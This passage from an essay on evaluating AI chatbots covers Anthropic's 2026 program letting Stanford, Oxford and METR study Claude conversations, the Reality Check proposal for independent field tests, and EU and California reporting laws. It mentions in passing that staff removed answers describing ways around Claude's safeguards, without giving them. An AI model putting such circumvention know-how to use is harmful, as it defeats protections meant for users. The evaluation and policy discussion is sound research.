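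In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. This contradicted earlier research suggesting that people mostly keep such work for themselves. Anthropic could object to the researchers' write-ups only over privacy, misuse, confidential information or factual accuracy, and the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed it.

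Their independence still had limits. The researchers never saw a conversation. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and Anthropic's staff reviewed the grouped answers before passing them on. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the staff removed or edited up to 3.3% of the groups of answers in each study, mostly because the answers described ways around Claude's safeguards. They also dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading answers.

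A badly worded question can easily make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Researchers who can read the conversations would soon notice the problem. The outside groups couldn't read them, so they first tried their questions on a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

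Anthropic gave the results to specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. This suggests that a company can share usage data, at least in this form, without exposing its users. However, Anthropic drew a new random sample for each study, so none of the groups could follow the same people over time. The project also doesn't yet let outsiders check a study like the one on disempowerment against the original conversations.

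### A proposal for independent field tests

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, propose an evaluation system that would depend less on the companies. Reva Schwartz had earlier helped design ARIA at NIST. She and her colleagues distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using AI. They argue that benchmarks are suited to measuring first-order effects, but that evaluating second-order effects requires people.

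Their process would start with the people a system is likely to affect, who would help decide what the evaluation should look for. Adversarial testers would then search for failures, and field tests would measure how often those failures occur in regular use. For the health chatbot, patients might say they most fear being told to wait when they shouldn't. Adversarial testers would look for symptoms that produce this advice, and a field test would show how many patients receive it and what they do next.

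Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests much more ambitious than NIST's pilot, in which hundreds or thousands of participants would use a system repeatedly over days or weeks in a protected setting. Researchers would randomly assign them to different conditions and ask what they did afterwards. Testing hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society would develop the methods, and independent organisations would run the tests.

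Field tests like this would avoid several weaknesses of monitoring. Random assignment provides a control group, participants agree to be studied, follow-up questions cover what happens outside the chat, and the developer doesn't decide what gets published. The tests could also be run before release.

Researchers still could not study rare harms this way. If 2,000 people each had 20 conversations, the test would cover 40,000. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 6,000, like severe potential to distort actions in Anthropic's study, would appear about seven times, too few for a useful comparison between groups. People in the middle of a crisis are also unlikely to enrol. Researchers would still need monitoring to find such cases, and could then design a trial around a pattern they found in the logs.

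Cost is the more practical objection. Schwartz and colleagues accept that many people consider this kind of work slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, but they don't estimate what the hubs would cost or say who would pay. The biology trial with novices cost $1.9 million, though a field test of a chatbot wouldn't need a laboratory. Schwartz and colleagues also concede that results from thousands of people don't automatically reveal effects on a whole society. Their proposal seems most worthwhile for products that many people rely on for serious decisions, where one bad design choice could affect millions.

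### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The code names red teaming and human uplift studies only as examples of suitable evaluation methods, so a developer can follow it without running a study with people.

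Companies that sign the code also commit to monitoring their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting user reports and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A company that learns its model may have contributed to a death must report this within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The required evaluations concern large-scale risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They would not normally test whether patients understand advice about chest pain.

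California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It doesn't require adversarial testing or studies with people. Another California law, on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but not how many of those users called it.
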